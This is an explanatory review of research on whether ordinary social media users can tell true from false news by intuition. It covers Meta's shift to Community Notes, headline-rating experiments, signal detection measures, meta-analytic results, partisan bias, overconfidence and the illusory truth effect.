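# Can ordinary users' intuition filter misinformation on social media?

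## What it means to say users can judge posts for themselves

The smell test is a quick judgement of whether a social media post seems true, based only on its wording, pictures, general look and the name of whoever published it. The reader does not open another page, run a search or ask anyone. People who trust the smell test argue that ordinary users can sense when a post is false, so platforms can leave much of the filtering to them.

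Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Pennycook and Rand use the word in the same broad sense in *The Psychology of Fake News*, a review of research on why people believe and share false stories. They do so because outsiders can seldom establish what the unknown author of an online falsehood intended.

### Three separate claims

The idea that users can judge posts for themselves combines three claims:

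- A person can tell true posts from false ones when someone asks.
- A person does so while scrolling, when nobody asks.
- Many such people together keep falsehoods from spreading.

The claim that users can judge posts for themselves can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence. To find out whether people can tell true from false, researchers show them items already known to be true or false and record their answers. To find out what people do while scrolling, researchers have to observe what they open, share and pass over without prompting them. To find out whether users stop falsehoods from spreading, researchers have to measure how many people see false posts and how far those posts travel across the whole platform.

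Users can be good at spotting misinformation without filtering it out. A user may recognise a false story at once if asked and still share it, because it is funny or because they never thought about its accuracy. Pennycook and Rand report a large gap between what people believe and what they share, and they attribute most of it to inattention. A user may also disbelieve a post but scroll past without doing anything to stop others from seeing it. Conversely, a crowd might filter well even if its members judge poorly individually, since errors in different directions partly cancel out when judgements are averaged.

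In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of many experiments, Pfänder and Altay warn that asking people to rate accuracy may improve their performance simply by drawing their attention to accuracy. People may be less discerning on a real feed. But they may also protect themselves there by avoiding sources with a bad reputation, which a headline test cannot measure.

Most misinformation experiments have measured belief. In *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023) reviewed 759 studies from January 2016 to July 2022 that showed participants misinformation. Of these, 78% measured belief, 18% measured intention to share, and only five studies, under 1%, measured actual sharing. Half of the studies used American samples, and nearly two thirds presented text without a picture. Fewer than 7% reported any delay between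 showing the item and measuring the response. The review does not cover research that tracks real traffic on platforms without showing participants anything, so it leaves out some of what researchers know about how misinformation spreads. Still, the experiments on belief, though numerous, are weak evidence about how people behave on a feed.

### Meta's change of policy

The question matters in practice because Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, now relies on notes written by users instead of outside fact-checking organisations to assess doubtful posts in the United States. The notes formally replaced the fact-checking programme in April 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. Meta says in *Community Notes*, a policy page updated on 9 September 2026, that it does not think it should be an arbiter of truth and would rather draw on "a broader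 range of voices" among its users. The feature has the same name as an older system on X, formerly Twitter, and a note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Meta has since begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and says it will move away from fact-checking there too if it becomes confident they work well. Its Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day. The board said notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking, partly because they often rely on it, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The news agency AFP, which wrote the article, takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme and so has a stake in the outcome.

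The new policy relies on more than users' intuition. Contributors have to sign up, and every note must link to a supporting source. Meta also still removes some misinformation itself, such as falsehoods likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Evidence about snap judgements is therefore only partly relevant to the policy, and it matters most for posts without a published note. American users who see such a post on Facebook no longer have a label from Meta's fact-checking partners to guide them, so they have to judge it for themselves.

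### The headline-rating experiment

Most evidence about that judgement comes from one type of experiment. Participants, nearly always online, see a series of news items, some true and some false. An item may look like a Facebook post, with a picture, a headline, an opening sentence and a source, or it may be just a headline. Participants rate the accuracy of each item, often on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Other versions of the experiment use a six- or seven-point scale, or ask for a yes or no.

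Pfänder and Altay collected 67 papers with this design, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. The average participant rated about 20 items. In almost every case the same person rated both true and false news, so researchers can compare that person's ratings of the two. In the American studies of political news that Pennycook and Rand pooled, half the headlines were true and half false, and half suited Democrats and half Republicans. On average, participants in experiments of this type rate true items as more accurate than false ones.

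In these studies, professional fact-checkers usually decide what counts as false. Researchers take the false items from the archives of organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and the true ones typically from mainstream news outlets. The false items are therefore fact-checked false news, a narrower category than misinformation, and a participant's score, strictly speaking, measures agreement with the fact-checkers.

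Experimenters have good reason to take false stories from a fact-checking archive, because someone has investigated each one and the verdict does not depend on the experimenter's opinion. But a story enters the archive only if a fact-checker chose to examine it and could reach a ruling. A slanted account of a real event is less likely to get in than an outright fabrication. Pennycook and Rand count slanted accounts as misinformation too, and think they probably make up a much larger part of what people read than fabrications do.

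In three of the papers that Pfänder and Altay collected, researchers automatically gathered headlines from news outlets as they were published, instead of using the archives. Participants rated these headlines, and so did fact-checkers or, in one case, the researchers themselves. Fresh headlines are closer to what a reader might see on a given day, before anyone has picked out the notable falsehoods.

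Users may also mean something else by "misinformation". Sharevski, Devine and colleagues, in *Folk Models of Misinformation on Social Media*, put open-ended questions to 235 American social media users who said they had come across misinformation. The most common view was that misinformation is political argument, in which facts are selected to push an agenda or win a dispute. The next most common was that it consists of stories out of context. Others thought of foreign propaganda or entertainment. Some described it as information that departs from known facts, as the researchers had expected most participants to do. Participants said they judged posts partly by gut feeling and odd language, and partly by checking facts.

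The sample came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so the ranking may not hold for users in general. Still, the result suggests that users and researchers judge success differently. A user whose gut feeling responds to political slant may reject an accurate story from a partisan outlet and think the judgement was right, while researchers would score it as an error in a headline experiment.

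### Discernment, sensitivity and response bias

The simplest score from such an experiment is discernment, the mean rating of the true items minus the mean rating of the false ones. A participant who gives true headlines an average of 3.0 and false headlines 2.0 has a discernment of 1.0. With yes-or-no answers, the score uses the share of items accepted instead of the mean rating, so a participant who accepts 70% of the true items and 30% of the false ones scores 0.40. A score of zero means the participant believes both kinds equally.

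Researchers cannot calculate discernment without true items, because if participants see only false stories, a person who is good at spotting falsehoods looks the same as a person who doubts everything. Many studies had no true items. In the review by Murphy and colleagues, 340 studies presented both true and false information, and only 52 of these reported a measure of discernment.

Even when a study includes true items, groups with equal discernment can judge news quite differently. Pfänder and Altay illustrate this with two hypothetical studies. Participants in the first accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, while participants in the second accept 80% and 50%. Discernment is 30 percentage points in both, but the first group does no better than chance on true news, and the second does no better than chance on false news. Pfänder and Altay measure this difference by subtracting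 the error rate on false news from the error rate on true news. The first group has a scepticism bias of 30 points (50 minus 20), and the second has a credulity bias of the same size.

Signal detection theory measures people's ability to tell true stories from false ones separately from their general tendency to believe or doubt. Psychologists first used it to study how people distinguish signals from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue for applying it to headlines in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. A person may correctly call a false story false because they can tell the difference or because they call most stories false, and a count of correct calls doesn't separate the two.

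In this theory every item gives the reader an impression of truth, which may be strong or weak. True items make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so some false stories seem truer than some true ones. The reader sets a threshold and accepts whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that true and false items make, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The formulas are:

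d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true items accepted) + z(share of false items accepted)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the bell curve below which that share lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.70) is about 0.52 because 70% of the curve lies below that point, and by symmetry z(0.30) is about −0.52. A reader with a positive c leans towards calling items false, and one with a negative c leans towards calling them true.

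Another measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), expresses sensitivity as a probability. It is the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 50% is guessing. Under the equal-variance normal model, in which the impressions from true and false items follow bell curves of the same width, it follows directly from d′:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the reverse of z. It takes a position on the bell curve and gives the share of the curve below it. In random pairs of one true and one false item, the true item's impression exceeds the false item's by d′ on average. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so the gap between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the gap is above zero is therefore Φ(d′/√2).

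Suppose that Reader A accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones. Reader B is warier and accepts 50% and about 15%.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted | 70% | 50% |
| False items accepted | 30% | about 15% |
| z of the two shares | 0.52 and −0.52 | 0 and −1.05 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | 0.52 |
| AUC | 77% | 77% |
| True share minus false share | 0.40 | 0.35 |

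The two readers are equally good at telling true items from false ones. Shown a random pair with one of each, either reader would rate the true item higher about 77% of the time. But Reader B sets a higher threshold for accepting an item, and so lets through half as many false items as Reader A but rejects half of the true ones. The simple difference is 0.40 for Reader A and 0.35 for Reader B, which makes Reader B look like the poorer judge.

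A stricter threshold lowers the score much more. A reader with the same d′ who accepted only 10% of true items would accept about 1% of false ones and score 0.09. But the distortion does not always appear. In Pfänder and Altay's hypothetical pair of studies, d′ is 0.84 in both, and c is 0.42 in one and −0.42 in the other. The difference between the acceptance rates for true and false items is the same in both studies because the thresholds are equally far from neutral, on opposite sides.

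A participant who accepts every true item and no false one has an infinite d′, so researchers must adjust perfect scores. One common rule replaces a share of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items, which turns ten out of ten into 95%. With so few items per person, an individual's d′ is a rough estimate. If the two bell curves differ in width, the formulas above no longer hold exactly, and researchers need a version that allows for unequal variances.

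### The dispute over difference scores

Pennycook and Rand describe the difference between mean ratings as similar to d′, and many researchers use it that way. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that this difference also depends on how people use the rating scale. Higham gives an example from his own career. When he taught in Canada, he gave student essays an average mark of about 70%. After moving to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, he re-marked his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%. He still had the same opinion of the essays, but he had changed the standard for each mark.

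Higham and colleagues show that such a shift changes the difference between the ratings of true and false news, because it does not move both equally. They modelled a 7-point scale for readers whose d′ is always exactly 1. The mean ratings of true and false news differ by 0.997 when the readers spread their answers over the whole scale, by 1.184 when their threshold is more doubtful, and by 2.180 when they are unbiased but answer mostly with 1s and 7s. AUC moves by only 0.019 across the same cases. Caution can therefore increase the difference on a multi-point scale, whereas it reduces the difference in the yes-or-no case of Readers A and B.

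Higham and colleagues calculated AUC using only the order of the ratings on the scale. They found the shares of true and false items rated 7, then the shares rated 6 or higher, and so on down the scale. Plotting each pair of shares gives a curve, and AUC is the area under it. This method does not require bell curves of equal width.

The choice of measure can change a finding. Bad News is an online game that teaches players the tricks behind fake news. In an earlier experiment, participants rated nine posts before and after playing. Their ratings of fake posts fell by more than their ratings of true ones, which looked like better discernment. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data using AUC as the measure of discernment and found 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The players' response bias, however, had clearly shifted towards doubt.

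Researchers still use difference scores partly because they can compute them from the average ratings that papers publish, while d′ and AUC require each participant's individual answers. Pfänder and Altay relied on mean ratings for this reason. Where they could get the individual answers, they repeated the analysis with d′ and c, and their main findings held. The objection is therefore weaker against the broad result that people rate true news above false news than against a small change in discernment after a game or a lesson, which a shift in the threshold could fully explain.

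A reader's threshold may also vary from post to post. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the ability to tell true from false, the overall threshold, and a "myside" tendency to accept information that fits one's own views. The same person might be as wary as Reader B about stories that favour the other party and far more lenient about stories that favour their own.

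A person's d′ also depends on the items being judged. The same reader will score higher on a set of crude fabrications than on a set of plausible ones. Pfänder and Altay therefore urge researchers to state what population of news they sampled and how far their results generalize beyond it.

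## How well people tell true news from false when asked

The best evidence that people can intuitively tell true news from false is the meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay. On average, participants in its 67 papers rated true news as more accurate than fact-checked false news by 1.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22). Of the 303 separate estimates of this difference, 298 were above zero. In all 40 countries studied, the average rating was higher for true news than for false.

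These figures describe people who had no help judging the news. Many of the papers tested ways of improving judgement, and Pfänder and Altay used the results from their control groups. This also makes publication bias less of a worry, because the original researchers wanted to show that their methods changed discernment and had little reason to care how high it was in the control group. Smaller studies did tend to report higher discernment, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Pfänder and Altay doubt that explanation because results vary widely even among the most precise studies, and the small studies were large enough to detect a much weaker effect.

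The result was not obvious in advance. People do no better than chance at detecting lies, because most of the verbal and non-verbal signs they look for are unreliable. Pfänder and Altay also cite a survey of 150 misinformation experts in which 53% agreed that people can tell truth from falsehoods and 25% disagreed.

### What a difference of 1.12 means

The figure of 1.12 is a Cohen's d, a measure that lets researchers combine results from different rating scales. The formula is:

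d = (mean rating of true news − mean rating of false news) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of ratings around their mean. It is the square root of the average of the variances of the true-news and false-news ratings.

If ratings of true and false news followed bell curves of equal width, with the average for false news 1.12 standard deviations lower, the two curves would share 58% of their area. About 87% of the ratings of true news would be above the average rating of false news. If one true and one false item were picked at random, the true one would have the higher rating 79% of the time. Someone who called items true when their ratings were above the midpoint between the two averages, and false otherwise, would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. These conversions are approximate because real ratings fall on a few points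 of a scale rather than along a smooth curve.

The difference looks smaller on the rating scale itself. When Pfänder and Altay converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36, or about 2.8 and 2.1 on the common four-point scale. Participants tended to judge both correctly, but they were far from sure.

Ratings differ between people as well as between headlines, since some people rate everything generously. Ratings of true and false news may therefore overlap less for one person than across a whole sample.

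Results also varied widely around the average. Differences between samples account for 92% of the variation among the 303 estimates, and sampling error for only 0.03%, so the studies measured different levels of discernment. The interval of 1.01 to 1.22 describes only the average, and a new study with other headlines or other people could easily get a result well outside it.

Pfänder and Altay looked for features of the studies that might explain the variation:

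- Discernment was 1.28 in studies with a four-point scale, but about 0.91 in studies that asked for a yes or no.
- It was about 1.22 in American samples and 0.99 elsewhere.
- It was slightly lower for political news than for news about COVID-19, although that difference was on the edge of statistical significance.
- It did not differ detectably between studies that named the source of each item and studies that left it out.

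The studies being compared differ in many other ways, so these comparisons do not show that the scale or the country caused the difference. Geographical coverage is also uneven, with only 6% of participants living in Asia and 2% in Africa.

### How many individuals can do it

Pfänder and Altay checked whether the high average came from a small group of excellent judges. They calculated a discernment score for each of 42,074 participants, using individual answers from 22 papers. Of these participants, 79.9% scored above zero, 7.7% scored zero, and 12.4% scored below zero, meaning they rated false news as more accurate than true news.

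Pfänder and Altay take this as a sign that the average result holds for most individuals. But it is easy to score above zero. A person who answers yes or no at random to ten true and ten false headlines has a 41% chance of scoring above zero and the same chance of scoring below it. A person who accepts each true headline with 70% probability and each false one with 30% probability has a 95% chance of scoring above zero.

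The observed 79.9% lies between 41% and 95%. If 72% of people judged as well as that second person and the other 28% guessed, the shares would almost exactly match those Pfänder and Altay found. This is only an illustration, because other mixtures would also fit and the real studies varied in the number of headlines and the answer scale. But it suggests that a sizeable minority had little or no ability to tell true from false among the headlines they saw.

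### Doubt about true news

Participants made slightly larger errors on true news than on false news. This scepticism bias averaged 0.32 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated true news an average of 0.40 below the perfect score of 1, and false news an average of 0.36 above the perfect score of 0. The bias is much less consistent than discernment, appearing in 203 of the 303 estimates and in 59% of individual participants.

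It also depends heavily on how researchers present the news and ask about it, as these averages from Pfänder and Altay show:

| Type of study | Scepticism bias (d) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.32 |
| Four-point scale | 0.51 |
| Yes or no | 0.22 |
| Seven-point scale | 0.01 |
| Headline only | 0.23 |
| Headline and picture | 0.45 |
| Headline, picture and opening sentence | 0.56 |

In studies with a seven-point scale, the bias almost disappears. Pfänder and Altay found no detectable effect of lopsided labels, so the labels on the four-point scale do not appear to explain the difference, even though "not at all accurate" is a stronger statement than "very accurate". Their comparison of yes-or-no answers with graded ones suggests that the bias arises both because participants call some true stories false and because they are less confident about the true stories they accept than about the false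 ones they reject.

The bias toward disbelief was more than twice as large when the news looked like a social media post as when participants saw only a headline. Participants told true news from false about equally well in both cases. People may be warier of anything that looks like a Facebook post.

Pfänder and Altay argue that doubting true news may be a bigger problem than believing false news. People see far more true news than false news, so even if they misjudged both at the same rate, rejecting true stories could do more damage to the accuracy of their beliefs.

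### News from the other political side

Pfänder and Altay used fourteen of the papers to test whether people are worse at telling true news from false when a story suits their own politics. The researchers in these studies typically ran a pretest to find out which headlines favoured Republicans and which favoured Democrats. They then asked participants to rate headlines of both kinds and state their own political views. A pro-Republican headline agrees with a Republican participant's politics and conflicts with a Democrat's.

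Whether news came from people's own side or the other side had no detectable effect on discernment. Discernment was 0.08 higher for news from the other side, with a confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.17. Even the top of that range is small compared with the overall average discernment of 1.12.

Participants were much more sceptical of news from the other political side than of news from their own. Their scepticism bias was 0.58 for the other side's news and −0.20 for their own side's, where a negative score means a lean towards credulity. The difference was 0.78, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.94. So politics seems to change how much evidence people demand before they accept a story, while leaving their ability to tell true from false about the same.

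Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they disagree with, but not too gullible about news they agree with. The second conclusion is less secure, because the interval for news from a participant's own side runs from −0.42 to 0.01, which fits a moderate credulity bias at least as well as no bias. Pfänder and Altay also call for comparisons with politically neutral headlines, which would show whether people relax their standards for their own side or tighten them for the other.

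Supporters of a party are more likely than its opponents to accept a false story that helps it. If the story circulates mainly among supporters, most of the people who see it will judge it more leniently than opponents would.

### Headlines that fact-checkers had not picked out

Most of the false stories in these experiments came from fact-checkers' archives. In slides for a talk in 2024, Pfänder and Altay said that their results probably apply only to fact-checked false news. In the published paper, they also say they cannot rule out that people's discernment comes partly from fact-checking organisations. A participant who rejects a well-known hoax may have heard that someone debunked it. If so, discernment could fall on a platform that stopped using fact-checkers.

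The news items in three of the 67 papers were chosen differently from those in the rest. All three papers used American participants, and together they contributed 53 of the 303 estimates but only 10,170 of the 194,438 participants. Pfänder and Altay found lower discernment in these papers than the overall average, and a credulity bias instead of the overall scepticism bias. Participants could still tell true news from false to some extent. Only five of the 303 estimates were zero or below, so at least 48 of these 53 were above zero.

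The three designs differ a lot, and only one closely fits Pfänder and Altay's description of headlines gathered automatically from news outlets.

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments run between late 2019 and late 2021, mainly to find out whether searching online helps people judge news. Each day, the researchers took the most popular article of the past 24 hours from each of five groups of outlets: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear leaning. Participants read each article on its original website, in most of the experiments within two or three days of publication, and said whether its central claim was true, whether it was false or misleading, or that they could not determine this.

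Fact-checking organisations were unlikely to have ruled on such recent articles, so Aslett and colleagues hired six professional fact-checkers from leading national media organisations to rate them, and treated the most common verdict as correct. In one experiment, the fact-checkers judged 102 articles true and 37 false or misleading, and reached no conclusion on 16.

Participants who had not been told to search correctly called true mainstream articles true 65% to 80% of the time. The effects that Aslett and colleagues report for four of the experiments imply that participants also called about 30% to 37% of the false or misleading articles true before any prompt to search. Participants read whole articles, and some searched on their own initiative, so the experiments don't test intuition alone. If anything, participants had more information than a user who glances at a post.

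For *Conservatives' susceptibility to political misperceptions*, Garrett and Bond (2021) questioned a panel of 1,204 Americans 12 times over six months. Every two weeks, they identified ten true and ten false political stories that were drawing high engagement on social media, then asked the participants to assess 20 statements, according to *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), an Ohio State University press release on the study. Choosing stories by engagement covers what was popular at the time better than a fact-checking archive does, but the set contains only political stories that had already gone viral.

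The third paper, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), used articles that Facebook supplied. Facebook's automated system favoured articles that were about civic or health topics, were spreading widely, or were predicted by its models to be false or misleading. The researchers removed dead links and articles without a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then randomly chose 207 of the rest. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant rated 20 articles from just the headline and opening sentence, and half also saw the name of the publisher's website.

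Allen and colleagues came close to testing intuition on the kind of material that a platform would send to fact-checkers. They were mainly interested in averaging many people's ratings, which worked much better than relying on individuals. They warn that their results do not show that individuals can reliably identify false information, and that participants "often misjudged headline veracity" even when the group did well. They also analysed an older set of headlines that researchers had picked by hand. Groups did substantially better on those headlines than on Facebook's articles, which suggests that the usual test material is easier than what a platform has to sort.

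Professional fact-checkers also found these articles hard to judge. Agreement among the fact-checkers Aslett and colleagues hired, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Allen and colleagues hired three fact-checkers, who could spend up to 30 minutes researching each article, and their kappa was 0.38. All three agreed on only 49% of the articles, and each gave a different verdict on 9%.

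Participants' discernment on such material may be low partly because the experts they are scored against disagree among themselves. Allen and colleagues found that groups of raters matched the experts much more closely on articles where the experts were unanimous. But a platform cannot set the disputed articles aside, because it does not know in advance which ones they are.

The figure of 1.12 is therefore probably too high for the popular stories that people see on a given day. It is unclear by how much, since the evidence comes from three American papers with different methods. Participants in these papers also showed a credulity bias, so the general finding that people doubt too much may partly reflect the false stories in the archives, which could be unusually easy to reject.

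### Who judges better and worse

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, studied which people are better at telling true news from false. They obtained the individual answers from 31 American experiments, conducted between 2006 and 2023, in which 11,561 participants aged 18 to 88 made 256,337 judgements about headlines. This let them measure each group's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (sensitivity) separately from its overall tendency to call headlines true or false (response bias).

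People with more education were just as likely to fall for misinformation as people with less, according to *Educated but easily fooled?*, a press release from the researchers' own institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Specific knowledge may matter more than years of schooling. In the experiment by Allen and colleagues, participants who knew more about politics agreed with the fact-checkers more often.

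Older adults, Democrats and people who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false, according to a summary of the study from the German press service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. The age finding contradicts the common picture of gullible older people and internet-savvy young ones. The older group was aged 48 to 88, according to heise online's *Meta-analysis*, and was also more sceptical of news in general. A result for such a wide age range may not hold for people in their eighties, and older people who take part in online experiments may be more comfortable with the internet than others of their age.

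Participants were more likely to judge a headline true if it was familiar or suited their politics. The political effect agrees with Pfänder and Altay's findings, although the two analyses probably share some experiments and so are not fully independent. Sultan and colleagues found that people who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true from false, but also tended to favour their own side more strongly.

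Several studies have found that Democrats or liberals are better than Republicans or conservatives at telling true news from false. Garrett and Bond found that conservatives were less able than liberals to distinguish true claims from false ones. Allen and colleagues found that Republicans agreed with fact-checkers less than Democrats did, even on nonpolitical articles, although their sample was not nationally representative.

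There are at least three possible explanations for this gap:

- **Supply.** Garrett says in the Ohio State University release that both sides make errors that favour their own side, but that much more misinformation supports conservative positions. Conservatives would then be wrong more often even if they were no more biased than liberals. This cannot account for the gap on non-political articles.
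- **Motivation.** Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found that when they gave people a reason to be accurate, a substantial part of the gap between liberals and conservatives closed. The participants improved at judging true headlines but not false ones. So some conservatives had apparently been rejecting true stories that they could recognise as true when they tried.
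- **The answer key.** Many Republicans do not trust the fact-checkers whose verdicts count as the right answers. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and 50% of Americans overall considered fact-checkers biased. Someone who rejects the fact-checkers' standards will score badly whether or not the fact-checkers are right in a given case.

These explanations are compatible, and the studies do not show how much each contributes.

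Traits that sound helpful can go along with doubt about true news as well as false news. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, students rated the reliability of both kinds. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, gave lower ratings to both. Students on vocational courses rated true news as less reliable than other students did, but rated false news about the same.

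### Whether people know how good they are

People who are bad at spotting falsehoods could look things up more often or hold back from sharing if they knew this about themselves. But most people seem to think they are better judges than they are.

The main evidence comes from *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021), which used two large, nationally representative surveys of Americans. Respondents judged headlines and estimated how their ability compared with other people's. About three in four overestimated their rank, and on average respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles too high.

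The most overconfident respondents were also more likely to visit untrustworthy websites, to misjudge claims about current events, and to say they would like or share false stories, especially those that suited their politics. If these people rely on their own judgement more than others do, then the people who use intuition most to filter news are also the worst at telling true from false.

Poor judges of news look more overconfident than good ones partly because researchers measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's actual rank from the rank they claim. Someone at the 5th percentile can hardly underestimate their rank, and someone at the 95th can hardly overestimate it, so the same pattern would appear even if everyone picked a rank at random. Random guessing would not explain the average overestimate of 22 percentiles, because the guesses would average out at about the middle. Still,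 the link between overconfidence and poor judgement is weaker evidence than it seems that confidence itself causes poor judgement.

*Reduce blind spots to improve news discernment?* (2024), by Lyons, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, later tested whether correcting people's view of their own ability would help. In this experiment, which is among those Pfänder and Altay collected, feedback on their performance made participants less overconfident but no better at telling true news from false. So overconfidence does not seem to limit discernment, at least in the short term, although less confident people might still decide to check a story before sharing it.

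Confidence may also be a poor guide to who judges well. The upper secondary students who were more confident in their ability to assess sources did not rate either true or false news significantly differently from their classmates. On this evidence, a platform would have no reason to expect its most confident users to flag false posts more accurately than others.

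## What quick judgements rest on

Participants in headline experiments do better than chance, so something in the post or in their memory must be helping them. According to *More than true or false*, a study of how people process contested scientific claims, the psychologists Brashier and Marsh suggested three possible bases for an intuitive judgement of truth: a general expectation about how often information is true, a feeling such as how easily the claim reads, and whether the claim agrees with what the reader recalls.

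*Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) used a false headline claiming that Iceland was short of men and paid immigrants $5,000 a month to marry Icelandic women. A reader who sees it on a feed compares it with what they know. They may know nothing about marriage in Iceland, but $60,000 a year is a lot for a government to pay anyone for getting married. They notice the headline's exclamation mark and perhaps the name of a website they have never heard of. They may also feel they have seen the story before. Within seconds they lean towards believing or disbelieving it, then scroll on or stop to think again.

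### Plausibility

Comparing a claim with existing knowledge works well when the reader knows something relevant and the falsehood is crude. In their review, Pennycook and Rand report that people who know more about politics are better at telling true political news from false, and that people with more basic science knowledge are better at judging claims about COVID-19.

The same check fails when a true story is surprising or a false one is ordinary. People will accept a made-up quotation that sounds like something the politician would usually say, and may reject an accurate report of something unprecedented. *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, an experiment with non-partisan headlines, notes that real headlines often look neither clearly true nor clearly false, which makes them harder to evaluate.

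Plausibility also depends on the reader's beliefs, which may be wrong. Someone who already thinks officials rigged an election will find a false story about destroyed ballots plausible. This reader is judging the story by what they already believe, just as the reader who doubted the story about Iceland did, and may feel just as sure.

### Source, tone and appearance

A source's name helps readers judge a story if they know the outlet and its reputation is deserved. It helps much less if the outlet is unknown, or if a usually reliable outlet has made a mistake. Across the studies Pfänder and Altay collected, naming the source made no detectable difference to discernment.

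*FakeNewsLab* (Ruffo and Semeraro, 2022) tested how seeing an article's source affects readers' judgements by randomly assigning volunteers to different versions of the same quiz. 7,298 Italian speakers judged 20 articles, half of them true. Some saw only the headline and a short excerpt, others also saw the source, and others could read the full text. Naming the source misled readers in some cases, and giving them the full text did not improve their overall accuracy. The volunteers found the quiz through the researchers' own social media pages and word of mouth, so they were probably not typical users.

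The quiz also tested readers on true stories that looked unreliable. To make the test harder, Ruffo and Semeraro mostly picked little-known true stories, some of which were badly written or had served as clickbait. On average, volunteers got 14.79 of the 20 articles right, but they called 60% of all articles false. These figures imply that they were right about roughly 84% of the false articles and only 64% of the true ones.

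Readers also have an idea of what a familiar source is likely to publish. Petrova (2026), in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims*, describes two experiments in which readers tended to think harder about political stories that contradicted what they expected from a particular outlet, and became better at spotting false claims. If so, readers may be least likely to notice that a story is false when it is what they expect from the outlet.

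Readers also pay attention to tone. The Engaging News Project found that headlines written as questions produced more negative reactions than traditional ones, especially on topics that participants found unappealing. But disliking a headline is different from judging it false, and tone seems to be a weak guide to truth. In the experiment with ambiguous headlines, the false items covered a wider range of negative sentiment and the true items a wider range of positive sentiment, but nearly 94% of all items were mostly neutral. The researchers had chosen headlines that avoided emotional content, so tone may be more informative on a real feed. Even there it can mislead, because an accurate report of a massacre will sound grim and a careful fabricator can copy the neutral style of a news agency.

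Pfänder and Altay's comparison of formats suggests that a post's appearance affects people's suspicion more than their ability to judge whether it is true.

### Familiarity and the illusory truth effect

A claim seems truer when people have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a claim easier to process, a quality known as fluency, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Fluency also has other sources. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* cites earlier research in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements that were easy to read or concrete.

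Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, tested whether repetition makes false news more believable, using actual fake-news headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Seeing a headline once made it seem more accurate both later in the same session and a week afterwards, even when the story clashed with the reader's politics or was labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. Repetition did not make entirely implausible statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate.

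*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui) argues that people's tendency to believe repeated statements may be a sensible response to a mostly honest world. In its model, a source is α times as likely to make any particular true statement as any particular false one. Each time the source independently makes the same statement, the odds that it is true are multiplied by α. If α is 2 and the reader starts out undecided, the probability rises from 50% to 67% after one statement, 80% after two and 89% after three. Repetition carries no information if α is 1, and should make the reader more doubtful if α is below 1.

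The model therefore predicts that repetition will help a credible source more than a poor one. In an experiment with 4,966 people, Orchinik and colleagues first showed each participant 16 headlines from either a high-quality source, with 12 true headlines, or a low-quality source, with 4. In three rounds, participants said whether they would like, comment on or share the headlines. They then rated their belief in 18 headlines on a 100-point scale, including three true and three false ones repeated from the first phase.

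Repetition raised belief by 2.0 points overall, by 3.8 points for false headlines and by 0.8 for true ones. The overall effect was 1.5 points smaller for the low-quality source. In a second experiment, 2,484 people rated statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Whether they trusted the speaker to tell the truth predicted how much repetition affected them better than any other factor measured, including how surprising or interesting a statement was.

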